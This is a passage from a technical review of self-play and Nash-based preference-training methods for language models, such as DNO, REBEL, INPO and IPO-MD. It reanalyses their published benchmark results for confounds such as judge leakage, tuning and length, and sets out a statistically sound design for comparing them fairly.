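| The teacher's choices between the student's answers, by DPO | 7.7% | 2.7% | 5.2% |

DNO falls between these two cases because it uses a DPO loss, but many of its winning responses are the teacher's own text. In the re-implementation, GPT-4o was teacher, annotator, judge and one of the two opponents, and it wrote the winning response in 23% to 67% of the new pairs in each round. GPT-4 Turbo had all four roles in the original DNO paper. If two judges gave a model an average win rate of 45%, leakage of 2.7% would put the related judge's win rate about one point above that average, and leakage of 18.4% would put it about eight points above. Nobody has measured where DNO lies in that range, and Tsai and colleagues warn against using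 these figures as a correction.

The ablations are inconclusive. Removing the gold responses should remove most of GPT-4o's style, yet it barely changed the raw win rate. But it also halved the length of the answers, so the effects of the two changes could have offset each other.

Using GPT-4-0613 as the opponent or an open-weight model as the annotator does not help, because GPT-4o was still the judge. SPPO, REBEL and INPO are less exposed to this problem because they have no gold responses, though a weaker form of it may remain where their annotators were trained on GPT-4's ratings.

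A judge that is also the opponent creates a bias in the other direction. If GPT-4o favours its own answers, every model scores too low against it, whereas leakage mainly helps models that learned from GPT-4o, so the two biases cannot be expected to cancel. Li, Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo ranked GPT models slightly higher than people did, and Claude models lower. Combining its verdicts with those of Gemini 1.5 Pro reduced this bias and raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.97.

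### What an average hides

Tests without a judge avoid these biases, but their averages can still mislead. Here are the leaderboard accuracies from the DNO paper, in percent:

| Test | Starting model | DNO, round 3 | SPIN rule, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science questions) | 60.9 | 67.2 | 66.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 63.5 | 54.2 | 44.8 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 81.8 | 85.2 | 86.2 |
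| MMLU (academic subjects) | 61.4 | 62.2 | 62.3 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 48.9 | 60.6 | 60.1 |
| WinoGrande (pronoun puzzles) | 73.8 | 75.3 | 75.9 |
| Published average | 65.2 | 67.5 | 66.0 |

DNO's average rose by 2.3 points, but its GSM8K accuracy fell by 9.3 points, which is about 120 of the test's 1,319 problems. Most of the improvement came from TruthfulQA, and the other five tests rose by only about half a point on average. Leaving out GSM8K would have doubled the gain. The average also rose under the SPIN rule, even though the model lost more than a quarter of its accuracy in mathematics.

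GSM8K accuracy fell in every round of DNO, with the largest drop in the first. Continuing the starting model's supervised training instead left accuracy at 64.1%, so extra training did not by itself cause the decline. The model may have become worse at arithmetic, or it may have started to write solutions in a form that the scoring software misreads. Reading a sample of the failed solutions would distinguish the two. A developer who checked only the leaderboard average and AlpacaEval would have missed the problem.

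### A fixed opponent and the Nash policy

A Nash policy wins at least half the time against every opponent, but AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard each test a policy against only one. Suppose that opponent always answers B in the three-answer game. A policy that always answers A then scores 70% and the Nash policy scores 50%, even though an opponent that always answers C would beat the first policy 60% of the time. Training that raises the benchmark score in this case moves the policy away from the Nash policy.

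A score below 50% is more informative, because a Nash policy cannot lose to any opponent that the game allows. But Tsai and colleagues define the Nash policy relative to a class of policies. GPT-4 Turbo may be better than any policy a 7-billion-parameter model can represent, so the large DNO run's model could still be close to the best in its class despite scoring 33%. In a game with a KL penalty, even the exact solution can lose to an opponent far from the reference policy. The judge's preferences may also differ from the annotator's. For example, SPPO trained on PairRM's preferences, so GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts do not measure how close SPPO came to solving its own game.

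Adding more models to a leaderboard does not fill the gap, because each is compared only with the same baseline model. The regression from Dubois and colleagues can predict the result between any two models on the leaderboard. But its prediction for a single prompt depends only on the difference between two scores, as in the Bradley-Terry model, so it cannot reveal a cycle on that prompt.

A direct test of whether the trained policy is a Nash policy would search for the opponent that beats it most often under the training preference function. If any opponent wins more than half the time, the policy is not a Nash policy, but failing to find such an opponent proves little. Tsai and colleagues did not run this search. They also did not evaluate the average of the policies from all rounds, which is the policy DNO's convergence guarantee covers.

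## Results when methods share a model, data and judge

The best-known scores for these methods are all length-controlled (LC) win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, which makes them look comparable:

| Method | LC win rate | Starting model |
|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 28.5 | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 |
| DNO | 33.1 | Orca-2.5, 7B |
| INPO | 42.6 | Llama-3-8B after supervised fine-tuning |
| SimPO | 44.7 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
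| REBEL | 50.0 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |

These scores cannot be used to rank the methods, because the starting models and annotators differed and only DNO had gold responses. SPPO's 38.8% would put it above DNO, but it started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The annotators ranged from PairRM to GPT-4 Turbo. The two highest scores in this table of Nash-based methods belong to SimPO and REBEL, which were trained without a game. SimPO is a variant of DPO, and REBEL, in its original experiments, maximised the score of a reward model.

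Llama-3-8B-Instruct gets different scores in different papers, even without further training. Gao and colleagues list it at 22.9% LC, 22.3 on Arena-Hard and 8.10 on MT-Bench. Zhang and colleagues list 24.8%, 21.2 and 7.97, which they copied from an earlier paper. A gap of two points between papers is therefore too small to interpret.

### Two REBEL scores, twenty points apart

Gao and colleagues report an LC win rate of 30.1% for REBEL in their introduction and 50.0% in a later table, both starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. According to the model cards the team published with the weights, the 30.1% model is Cornell-AGI's *REBEL-Llama-3*, which learned from the FsfairX reward model and sampled new responses for every batch of 32. The 50.0% model is the second-round *REBEL-Llama-3-Armo-iter_2*, which learned from ArmoRM and trained on the best and worst of five responses to each prompt.

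| Run | LC win rate | Raw win rate | MT-Bench | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.9 | 22.6 | 8.10 | 75.3 |
| FsfairX, first pass | 30.1 | 32.6 | 8.16 | 75.6 |
| FsfairX, second pass | 31.3 | 34.2 | 7.83 | 75.4 |
| ArmoRM, round 1 | 48.3 | 41.8 | 8.13 | 75.8 |
| ArmoRM, round 2 | 50.0 | 48.5 | 8.07 | 75.4 |

All of these runs used UltraFeedback prompts and the REBEL loss. After one pass over the data, changing both the reward model and how pairs were made raised the LC score by 18 points. No change of loss in the matched comparisons below had as large an effect on the same benchmark.

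The published runs do not separate the effect of the reward model from that of the sampling scheme, and the step size may have changed too. But Zhang and colleagues also used FsfairX in some of their runs, and INPO reached 37.6% with it from a starting model that scored only 16.0%. FsfairX therefore does not limit a policy to 30%, and the selection of pairs or the step size probably explains part of the gap.

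Length probably explains another part. After one pass, the raw win rates differ by 9 points, half the LC gap. The FsfairX model's raw win rate is higher than its LC win rate, while the ArmoRM model's is lower, as one would expect if the ArmoRM model wrote shorter answers. The two models score about the same on MT-Bench and GSM8K.

### REBEL and DPO on identical pairs

Gao and colleagues also trained DPO on the same pairs REBEL used in its first ArmoRM round. Both runs started from the same model and made one pass over the data, so this is the best-controlled comparison of losses in the REBEL paper.

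| Loss | AlpacaEval LC | AlpacaEval raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.9 | 41.6 | 34.0 | 8.11 | 66.1 | 74.6 |
| REBEL | 48.3 | 41.8 | 34.5 | 8.13 | 66.3 | 75.8 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that using the size of the reward gap, and not only its sign, helps. REBEL leads on eight of the ten scores they report, but six of those leads are half a point or less. With 805 prompts, the sampling error of a raw win rate near 42% is about 1.7 points. The lead on GSM8K is 16 problems out of 1,319.

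A single pair of runs cannot establish the remaining 3.4-point difference in LC win rate, because three nominally similar Llama runs in the DNO re-implementation differed by 7.6 points. If the difference is real, it probably comes from answer length, since the two models won equally often before the adjustment for length. The results table does not report the answer lengths needed to confirm this.

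The comparison is also narrower than the names of the losses suggest, because it tests only two ways of weighting the same pairs. With η at 10⁶, REBEL's targets were so far away that its loss mostly weighted each pair by its reward gap, whereas DPO weights all pairs equally at the start of training.

REBEL scored 50.0% and DPO 44.9%, but REBEL had a second round of training and DPO did not. A fair comparison would give DPO a second round of training on new pairs.

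### REBEL on Reddit summaries

The REBEL paper's other large comparison uses TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries. At each model size, every method that Gao and colleagues trained started from the same supervised model. The online methods learned from the same reward model, and offline DPO learned from human comparisons. GPT-4 then compared each model's summaries with human-written ones for 600 posts. These are the win rates in percent:

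| Method | 1.4B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised start | 24.9 | 28.2 | 45.2 |
| Offline DPO | 42.7 | 53.7 | 68.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 47.2 | 63.1 | – |
| PPO | 51.7 | 67.4 | 77.6 (from another paper) |
| RLOO, four samples | – | – | 77.9 (from another paper) |
| REBEL | 55.1 | 70.2 | 78.1 |

(RLOO is a policy-gradient method that judges each sample against the other samples for the same prompt.)

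Iterative DPO is the most informative baseline because it differs from REBEL mainly in not using the size of the reward gap. It scored 7.9 points lower than REBEL at 1.4B and 7.1 points lower at 2.8B. The scores are averages over three seeds, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points for each method, so random variation between training runs is unlikely to explain the differences.

At 2.8B, REBEL and iterative DPO ended at nearly the same KL divergence from the starting model (29.0 and 28.1), so REBEL's result does not come simply from moving farther from it. Output length could have had only a small effect, because the limit was 53 tokens.

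PPO's results offer some independent support, since PPO also uses the size of the reward and beat iterative DPO by more than four points at both model sizes. Gao and colleagues took their PPO implementation from a separate project devoted to this task, so it is probably a strong baseline.

Two details weaken the case. The first is tuning. At 2.8B, Gao and colleagues tried four values of η:

| η | Win rate | Difference from iterative DPO | KL from start |
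|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 55.5 | −7.6 | 10.4 |
| 0.7 | 59.9 | −3.2 | 14.2 |
| 1.0 | 70.2 | +7.1 | 29.0 |
| 2.0 | 62.5 | −0.6 | 16.9 |

REBEL's scores vary by 14.7 points across the four values of η, about twice its lead over iterative DPO, and at three of those values it scores below iterative DPO's 63.1%. The list of settings includes only one penalty weight for iterative DPO, 0.05. A larger η sets larger targets, yet the policy moved less at 2.0 than at 1.0, so something other than the loss, such as unstable optimisation or variation between runs, must have affected these results.

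The paper's printed loss for the iterative DPO baseline also misplaces the sign of the reward difference, multiplying log σ(βh) by it instead of putting it inside σ. When the first response is the worse one, the printed loss can fall without limit, and its gradient doesn't shrink toward zero as it would under DPO. This may be only a typo, but if the code has the same error, the baseline was trained with the wrong loss on about half its pairs.

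There is no iterative DPO run for the 6.9B model. REBEL leads PPO and RLOO by half a point or less, and the standard deviation across REBEL's seeds is 1.7, so the three methods are tied.

The gain from online data is clearer. At 2.8B, offline DPO reached nearly the same reward as REBEL (2.40 against 2.44), but it moved more than twice as far from the starting model and its win rate was 16.5 points lower. Its high reward evidently came from summaries that the reward model scored too highly.

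### REBEL against APA and on images

In their first chat experiment, Gao and colleagues reused the starting model, reward model and prompts behind Starling-LM-7B-alpha, which its developers had trained with a method called APA. REBEL reached an LC win rate of 17.3% against APA's 14.7%, and scored 8.06 on MT-Bench against 7.43. Gao and colleagues say that REBEL wins on both benchmarks, but its raw win rate was lower than APA's, at 12.8% against 14.2%.

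This comparison has an advantage over most others in this literature because the baseline was tuned by its own developers. It still doesn't test the loss alone, because Gao and colleagues trained only the last four layers of the network and evaluated the released APA model instead of training one to match.

The REBEL paper also applies the method to an image generator, with a model's predicted aesthetic ratings as the reward. REBEL improved faster than a PPO-style baseline at first, then reached about the same reward. The faster start could be due to REBEL's learning rate, which was three times as high as the baseline's.

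### The IPO-MD tournament

Calandriello and colleagues ran the only one of these experiments in which every method met every other directly. Six online methods started from the same supervised model, with 770 million parameters, and learned to summarise news articles. After choosing settings, Calandriello and colleagues trained each method with three seeds. They then matched each seed of one method with each seed of another on 2,000 articles, and PaLM 2 picked the better summary. The table shows how often the method in the row beat the method in the column, in percent:

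| | IPO-MD | SLiC | DPO | Nash-MD-PG | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online IPO | 51.5 | 60.8 | 60.8 | 62.1 | 79.1 |
| IPO-MD | | 59.4 | 60.0 | 60.8 | 77.8 |
| Online SLiC | | | 50.7 | 52.1 | 72.8 |
| Online DPO | | | | 52.0 | 72.7 |
| Nash-MD-PG | | | | | 72.9 |

SLiC replaces DPO's logistic loss with a hinge loss, which stops pushing the two responses in a pair apart once τh reaches 1. RL uses an ordinary policy gradient to optimize the policy against a reward model.

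Online IPO and IPO-MD are level, since the 1.5-point lead between them is smaller than the 2.4-point standard deviation of their nine matches. Both beat SLiC, DPO and Nash-MD-PG by about 60 to 40. The nine matches between any two methods are not independent because they share only six trained models. A rough calculation that allows for this gives a standard error of 2.5 points for the IPO–DPO result, so IPO's lead over DPO is solid for this task and model.

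The results do not support a division between game-based methods and the rest. Nash-MD-PG is derived directly from the game, but it did no better than DPO or SLiC. With equal settings it also has the same solution as IPO-MD, which beat it 61% of the time. The gap must come from the optimisation. IPO-MD adjusts both responses in a pair, which can make the gradient less noisy. The learning rates also differed (10⁻⁴ for IPO-MD and 3 × 10⁻⁵ for Nash-MD-PG), as did the penalties.

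Online IPO's lead over online DPO is more interesting because the two methods differ only in the loss and its tuned penalty, τ. The best τ was 1 for IPO and 5 for DPO. When win rates are all near one half, online DPO with penalty τ behaves like online IPO with penalty τ/4, so DPO's 5 is equivalent to about 1.25 for IPO. That is about as close a match as the grid of 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 10 allowed. This relationship also fits a separate sweep, in which the two losses scored about the same at small τ and IPO's score fell sooner as τ grew. Unequal regularisation is therefore a poor explanation for IPO's lead.

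The baseline printed in Calandriello and colleagues' paper also contains an error. The background section gives the DPO loss correctly, but the version in the implementation section lacks the logarithm and the minus sign. Without the logarithm, the loss would have no finite minimum even when the preference model supplies probabilities, so it would not keep the policy near the reference. It is unclear from the paper which version was used in the experiments.

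Tuning was more even here than in most of this literature. Calandriello and colleagues report trying the same five values of the penalty τ for each method except RL, saving a checkpoint every 2,000 steps up to 30,000, and keeping the one that won most often against a fixed RL policy. The final matches used different articles. SLiC did best at τ = 10, the largest value tried, so a larger one might have done better. Nash-MD-PG's chosen value of 0.008 is not among the five, so its search must have differed from the one they describe.

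RL had the least tuning, with its checkpoint chosen from six penalty values compared after 10,000 steps. It also learned from a reward model, while the others used a pairwise preference model. These differences make the 79% against RL, the most striking result in the table, the hardest to attribute to an algorithm.

Calandriello and colleagues read the tournament as a sign that online IPO and IPO-MD are closer to a Nash policy. Online IPO won all five of its matches on average, but five opponents are very few, and PaLM 2's preferences are not those of the model that defined the training game. The results also contain no cycle among the methods for a Nash policy to exploit. A Bradley-Terry model, which gives each method a single strength score, predicts all fifteen match results to within two points. Cycles on individual articles could still have cancelled out in the averages.

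The source of the pairs also mattered here, with online IPO and online DPO doing much better than their offline versions. But Calandriello and colleagues point out that the setting strongly favours online training, because the starting model could already write good summaries. They also note that they tested a small model on one task, and that a general chat assistant would need its own experiments.

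### INPO, SPPO and iterative DPO from one start

The INPO paper comes closest to a matched chat comparison of game-based methods. Zhang and colleagues ran iterative DPO, SPPO and INPO from the same supervised Llama-3-8B model and used the same 8B pairwise model as annotator. They also ran INPO without its penalty for distance from the reference policy.

| Method | AlpacaEval LC | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench | Average of six academic tests |
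|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 16.0 | 10.2 | 7.52 | 55.5 |
| Iterative DPO | 28.5 | 29.6 | 8.29 | 58.8 |
| SPPO | 32.8 | 29.2 | 8.26 | 59.5 |
| INPO, no reference penalty | 41.6 | 36.5 | 8.31 | – |
| INPO | 42.6 | 37.8 | 8.43 | 60.0 |

SPPO beats iterative DPO by 4.3 points on AlpacaEval but is marginally behind it on the other two chat benchmarks. INPO is clearly ahead of both methods on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. Each method has only one score per benchmark, with no spread across seeds, but INPO's leads of 8 to 14 points are larger than run-to-run variation would normally produce.

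Most of INPO's lead on model-judged chat answers disappears on the academic tests, where its average is 1.2 points above iterative DPO's and 0.5 above SPPO's. The difference from iterative DPO comes from two tests, TruthfulQA and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions such as a required format. All three methods raised the GSM8K score from 73% to about 81%, but fell slightly below the starting model on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

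In SPPO's own paper, the method gained 15.9 LC points over Llama-3-8B-Instruct with PairRM as annotator. Zhang and colleagues' SPPO baseline gained 16.8 points, starting from a weaker model and using a larger annotator. The comparison is imperfect because a weaker start and a better annotator might both have made larger gains possible, but the baseline was at least working.

Zhang and colleagues report that ONPO, the optimistic successor to INPO, improves AlpacaEval 2.0 results over the strongest baseline by 21.2% with Mistral-Instruct and 9.9% with Llama-3-8B. These are relative gains, so for a baseline at 40% they would mean about 8.5 and 4 points. Because ONPO takes larger effective steps than plain self-play at the same λ, a baseline with a smaller λ might close some of the gap.

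The ranking of methods can also depend on when the comparison stops. In the COMAL paper's Llama runs, INPO's performance dropped sharply at the seventh iteration. A comparison after three iterations, like the one in the INPO paper, would end too early to show that drop.

### When the baseline hardly works

The DNO re-implementation contains a useful accident. Tsai and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with SPPO and with online DPO, and both models ended below their starting point:

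| Model | LC against GPT-4o | Raw against GPT-4o | LC against GPT-4-0613 | Raw against GPT-4-0613 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.7 | 35.5 | 49.6 | 62.2 |
| SPPO | 31.3 | 34.2 | 45.9 | 59.4 |
| Online DPO | 29.9 | 32.6 | 42.2 | 58.1 |
| DNO, round 3 | 45.3 | 48.3 | 70.2 | 74.6 |

Tsai and colleagues decline to conclude from DNO's 14-point lead over SPPO that DNO is the better method, because they tuned the two baselines only by choosing between two learning rates after the first epoch. That choice changed the win rate against GPT-4-0613 by 5 to 10 points in their experiments. SPPO's developers had raised a closely related model by 16 points, so the method can work on models of this kind.

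This failure was easy to notice because the scores went down. If the SPPO run had instead gained 7 points, about half of DNO's gain, readers would have attributed the remaining gap to the algorithms. A baseline that improves but underperforms is much more misleading than one that fails outright, because only someone who knows how well the method can perform will recognise the problem.

Researchers can produce such a baseline in good faith. They spend months tuning their own method, then take the baseline's settings from a paper that used a different model, annotator or batch size. REBEL's sweep over η shows how much this can lower a baseline's score. If another team had used REBEL as a baseline with η = 0.7, REBEL would have scored 59.9% instead of 70.2% and lost to iterative DPO.

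### How much is left for the loss

INPO's lead over iterative DPO, 14.1 LC points, is the largest in any of the matched chat results. INPO's distinctive contribution to the game is the reference penalty. Without it, the loss is the IPO loss with the previous policy as its reference. In the ablation, that version still beats iterative DPO by 13.1 points, so the penalty accounts for 1.0 of the 14.1. With the reward model as annotator, it accounts for 2.2 of 9.3. The penalty helps consistently across benchmarks, and Zhang and colleagues describe its benefit as a clear margin, but on AlpacaEval the gain is about the size of the sampling error.

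The other 13 points come from the difference between a squared and a logistic loss, and from any differences in reference policy, step size and length of training. The shape of the loss is unlikely to explain all of that gap. If λ was 0.002, as in the COMAL paper's best INPO runs, the target for h is 250. While h is far below that target, the squared loss pushes every pair apart with almost constant force. The DPO loss also starts with equal force on every pair and weakens only when τh approaches 1. Early in a round, the gradients of the two losses therefore point in the same direction and differ in scale, which optimisers such as Adam largely remove. If INPO gained by continuing to push after the DPO loss had weakened, a smaller τ would let DPO do the same.

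SPPO gives another reason for doubt. It scored 8.8 LC points below the version of INPO that, like SPPO, uses a squared loss measured from the previous policy and has no reference penalty. When the samples are random draws from the policy, the two methods' average updates are proportional at the start of a round, so a gap this large probably reflects pair selection or tuning.

The better-controlled comparisons suggest smaller effects. On identical chat pairs, REBEL's weighting by reward gap raised the LC win rate by 3.4 points but did not measurably change the raw win rate. On Reddit summaries, regression on reward gaps beat iterative DPO by 7 to 8 points, subject to the doubts about tuning and the printed loss. In the news tournament, online IPO beat online DPO 61% of the time, but head-to-head results exaggerate the difference compared with scores against a common opponent. Against the RL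 policy, online IPO won 79.1% of the time and online DPO won 72.7%, a gap of 6.4 points.

These estimates are consistent with a real effect of the loss, more clearly in summarisation than in chat. They provide much less evidence about Nash-based training, because REBEL and its DPO baselines all learned from a single reward score, and the method derived most directly from the Nash game tied with DPO in the tournament.

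## How to run a fair comparison

Most published comparisons of these methods change the training pairs, the tuning or the length of training along with the loss. An experiment can separate the effects of these factors if it changes one at a time and uses enough prompts and training runs to tell a real difference from noise.

### What every run should share

Every run should start from the same weights, at the model size you intend to use. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes on school mathematics, using the same code for every method except for the loss. Among five offline methods, SimPO came last at 1.5 billion parameters, with 38.7% on GSM8K, and first at 7 billion, with 85.8%. A pilot on a small model can therefore catch bugs, but its ranking of the methods may not hold at a larger size.

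A fair comparison requires separate sets of prompts for training, tuning and testing, and a search for overlap between them. Tsai and colleagues found at most 13 of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions in their training data, too few to explain their results.

A fair comparison uses one annotator throughout, generates the gold responses once, and reuses them in every run that needs them. It also shows the annotator the candidates in random order. Tsai and colleagues always put the gold response last, so any bias GPT-4o has for or against the last position affected the gold response every time.

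### Eight runs that separate the effects

Practical DNO and iterative DPO have the same loss when both measure the log-ratio difference h from the previous policy. Training both on the same pairs would therefore mean running one algorithm twice. To compare them, the experiment has to give DNO its own pair rule:

| Method | Loss | Pairs | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | −log σ(βh) | best and worst candidate | with gold, without gold |
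| IPO | (h − 1/(2τ))² | best and worst candidate | with gold, without gold |
| REBEL | (λh − rating gap)² | best and worst candidate | with gold, without gold |
| DNO | −log σ(βh) | DNO's margin rule and look-back | with gold, without gold |

All eight runs compute h relative to the previous policy. IPO usually uses a fixed reference policy instead, and measuring the effect of that policy requires a separate run.

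For each prompt, the annotator rates six sampled responses and the gold response together. After the rating, the runs without gold responses discard the gold one, and the runs with gold responses discard one sample at random. Both then make pairs from six candidates and use the same number of annotator queries, and the gold response has influenced the ratings equally in both.

A fair comparison also fixes the number of pairs, which varies under DNO's rule. With 20,000 prompts per round, every run could train on 20,000 pairs. DNO's would include its look-back pairs and be drawn at random from all the pairs that pass its filter. If some prompts yield no pair because all their candidates have equal ratings, the number should be lowered for every run. At a batch size of 64, each run then makes about 310 updates per round.

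These are the contrasts to plan for:

| Contrast | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| IPO against iterative DPO | the effect of a squared loss with a finite target |
| REBEL against IPO | the effect of using the size of the rating gap |
| DNO against iterative DPO | the effect of DNO's pair rule and look-back together |
| Gold against no gold, same method | the effect of training on a stronger model's text |
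| DNO's gain from gold against iterative DPO's gain | whether DNO's pair rule makes better use of gold responses |

Gao and colleagues compared REBEL with iterative DPO, which differs from it in both the shape of the loss and the use of the reward gap between responses. IPO uses squared error like REBEL but, like DPO, ignores the size of the gap. Four more runs, with REBEL and IPO on DNO's pairs, would show whether the best loss depends on how the pairs are chosen.

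All eight runs begin with the same model, so they can use the same samples and ratings in round 1. The scores at the end of round 1 compare REBEL, IPO and DPO on identical pairs. In later rounds, each model generates its own samples, so the scores also reflect how each loss changes the later training data. Reporting both sets of scores would separate the two effects.

None of these contrasts tests the case for Nash-based training, because the ratings put each prompt's candidates in a single order.

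### Equal tuning

A fair comparison gives each method the same number of trials and uses them to tune the settings that matter for that method. Six trials could combine two learning rates with three values of β for DPO, τ for IPO or λ for REBEL. If the best value lies at the edge of the range, evaluators should extend the range for every method. They should choose each method's best settings on the tuning prompts, then retrain with new seeds and score the results on the test prompts, so that a lucky trial cannot inflate the final result.

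Calandriello and colleagues followed the last step, but their search was uneven. They tried two mixture weights with each penalty for IPO-MD and Nash-MD-PG, which gave those methods twice as many settings as online IPO. Retraining removed the benefit of lucky draws, but IPO-MD and Nash-MD-PG still benefited from the wider search.

Li ran every method with its published default settings and argues that this is how practitioners use them. Default settings are a fair test of how well a method works without tuning, but a poor test of losses whose step sizes depend on the data. In Li's runs, SPPO's training loss diverged to 84, which suggests a bad setting.

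### When to equalise cost instead

Training every method on the same data shows which loss gets more out of the same information. A developer choosing a method under a fixed budget should instead let each method use that budget in the way that works best for it.

Comparing runs at equal data and at equal cost can lead to different conclusions about gold responses. In the DNO re-implementation, gold responses accounted for about half of the GPT-4o calls, so a run without them could rate candidates for about twice as many prompts with the same number of calls. If gold responses improve results at equal data but worsen them at equal cost, they are useful but not worth their cost. The number of calls is only a rough measure of cost, because a rating query contains all the candidates and a gold query contains only the prompt.

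Comparisons involving online training should also account for training time. In Li's experiments at 1.5 billion parameters, an online reinforcement learning method beat supervised training by 3.6 points on GSM8K but took about six times as long.

At the speed of the DNO re-implementation, running the grid's eight configurations with five seeds each would take roughly 5,600 to 7,200 GPU-hours, not counting tuning. It would also take about 1.7 million rating queries, even if all the runs share the ratings from round 1. An annotator with open weights would lower the cost.

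### Judging the answers

The judge should come from a different developer than the teacher and the annotator, because judges can favour students of related models. A second judge from a third developer would help reveal the first judge's biases. At least one judge should have open weights, so that other researchers can still use it to score new methods years later.

In a fair comparison, the judge sees each pair of answers in both orders. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) counts a win only if the judge prefers the same answer both times, and otherwise records a draw, worth half a win.

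A fair comparison includes the mean and median answer length and the share of answers that hit the token limit, alongside the raw and length-controlled win rates. It also helps to report the win rate on prompts where the two answers have similar lengths. If a lead disappears on those prompts, it probably depends on length, though the prompts are not a random sample.

Capability tests should cover mathematics, knowledge and instruction-following, with a separate score for each. GSM8K should be scored both strictly, by requiring a particular answer format, and flexibly, by searching the response for a number. Li's untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% with the strict rule and 62.9% with the flexible one. If DNO's loss in mathematics came from formatting, its flexible score would drop little or not at all.

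### How many prompts

The standard error of a win rate near 50% on 805 prompts is √(0.25/805), or 1.76 points. The standard error of the difference between two independent evaluations is √2 times as large, or 2.49 points, so the scores must differ by about 4.9 points for 95% confidence. A true difference of 4.9 points would reach that threshold only half the time.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of prompts that an experiment needs:

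n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / δ²

Here δ is the difference to detect and K is the number of answers each model gives to each prompt. The term ω² is the variance, across prompts, of the difference between the two models' chances of winning. The terms σ_A² and σ_B² are the average variances of a single verdict for a fixed prompt. For a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference, (z₁ + z₂)² is (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 7.85.

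If the analysis ignores the pairing of results by prompt, the variances add up to 0.5 and detecting 3 points takes about 4,350 prompts. Pairing subtracts one model's result from the other's on each prompt, which removes the variation that comes from prompts being easy or hard for both. The table assumes that each model's chance of winning is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts, with a correlation of 0.5 between the models. The differences are in points:

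| Analysis | Standard error, 805 prompts | Needed for 95% confidence | Detectable with 80% power | Prompts to detect 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 2.5 | 4.9 | 7.0 | 4,350 |
| Paired, one answer | 2.3 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 3,650 |
| Paired, four answers | 1.4 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 1,450 |
| Paired, ten answers | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 1,000 |

(Miller's examples use ω² = 1/9 under these assumptions, but the formula for paired variance gives 1/12, which the table uses.)

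Pairing alone has limited benefit because a single verdict per prompt is mostly noise. Extra answers reduce that noise, but each needs another verdict from the judge. Detecting a 3-point difference takes 5,800 verdicts per model with four answers per prompt and 3,650 with one. New prompts are therefore a better use of verdicts when they are available, and extra answers are mainly useful when a benchmark has a fixed set of prompts.

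Lowering the sampling temperature also makes answers less variable, but Miller advises against doing this to reduce noise because it changes the model being tested.

Comparing two methods directly can be more sensitive than comparing their results against a common opponent. On 805 prompts, online IPO's win over online DPO in the IPO-MD tournament would be about six standard errors from a tie. The gap between the two methods' results against the RL policy would be about three standard errors in an unpaired analysis.

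AlpacaEval prints a standard error for length-controlled win rates, at most 0.26 points in the evaluations by Tsai and colleagues, but it covers only the error of the regression fit and leaves out the sampling of prompts. A bootstrap would include both by repeatedly drawing 805 prompts at random with replacement, refitting the regression, and measuring how much the score varies. For simpler scores, *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library that handles paired results and repeated answers.

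### How many training runs

More prompts can't remove the variation between training runs. If this variation has a standard deviation of s points and each method has S runs, it adds 2s²/S to the variance of the difference. Suppose s is 1.5 and each run gives one answer to each of 805 prompts. With one run per method, the standard error of the paired difference is 3.1 points, and two methods must differ by 6.1 points for the difference to be statistically significant. With five runs per method, these figures fall to 1.7 and 3.3. The exact thresholds are slightly higher, because a few runs give only a rough estimate of s.

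The standard deviation across seeds can itself vary widely. Li's largest experiment covered 20 variants of DPO, including IPO and SPPO, with five seeds each, and their standard deviations ranged from 0.6 to 5.1 points. Plain DPO had a standard deviation of 2.3 points in this experiment and 0.6 in a later one with three seeds.

None of the variants was significantly better than plain DPO. The best gained 4.1 points, which was not significant after correcting for 19 comparisons. Li concludes that changes to the loss have a negligible effect and states that the design had 80% power to detect a one-point difference. With five runs per method and a standard deviation of 2.3, however, that power is well below 20%. After the correction, a difference would have to be nearly 8 points to have an 80% chance of reaching significance. The experiment is good evidence against large gains from these losses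 at their default settings, but it could easily have missed gains of 3 or 4 points.

Li also found that changing the seed had no effect in many runs because the component that shuffles the training data ignored the seed. It is worth checking that different seeds produce different weights before trusting a standard deviation.

Eight configurations allow 28 pairwise comparisons, and at the 5% level one or two would look significant by chance. It is better to choose the comparisons in advance and correct only for those. With five comparisons, each needs a 1% threshold, which raises the number of prompts required by about half.

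A null test checks the whole pipeline. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples from the same model, so the true difference is zero. A stronger test within the grid is to train iterative DPO twice with different sets of seeds and treat the results as two methods. If the analysis often shows a significant difference between them, its error bars are too small.

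### A round-robin and the worst result

A fixed opponent can't show whether a policy is hard to beat. A round-robin, in which every method meets every other, comes closer, and the number to look at is each method's worst win rate. These are the figures from the IPO-MD tournament:

| Method | Worst win rate | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Online IPO | 51.5 | IPO-MD |
| IPO-MD | 48.5 | Online IPO |
| Online DPO | 39.2 | Online IPO |
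| Online SLiC | 39.2 | Online IPO |
| Nash-MD-PG | 37.9 | Online IPO |
| RL | 20.9 | Online IPO |

Online IPO's minimum covers only these five opponents, and one from outside the tournament might beat it easily.

A method's lowest measured win rate is also biased downwards. If a method were evenly matched with five opponents and the measured win rates had independent errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the lowest would average about 47%. IPO-MD's minimum of 48.5% is therefore not evidence of a weakness.

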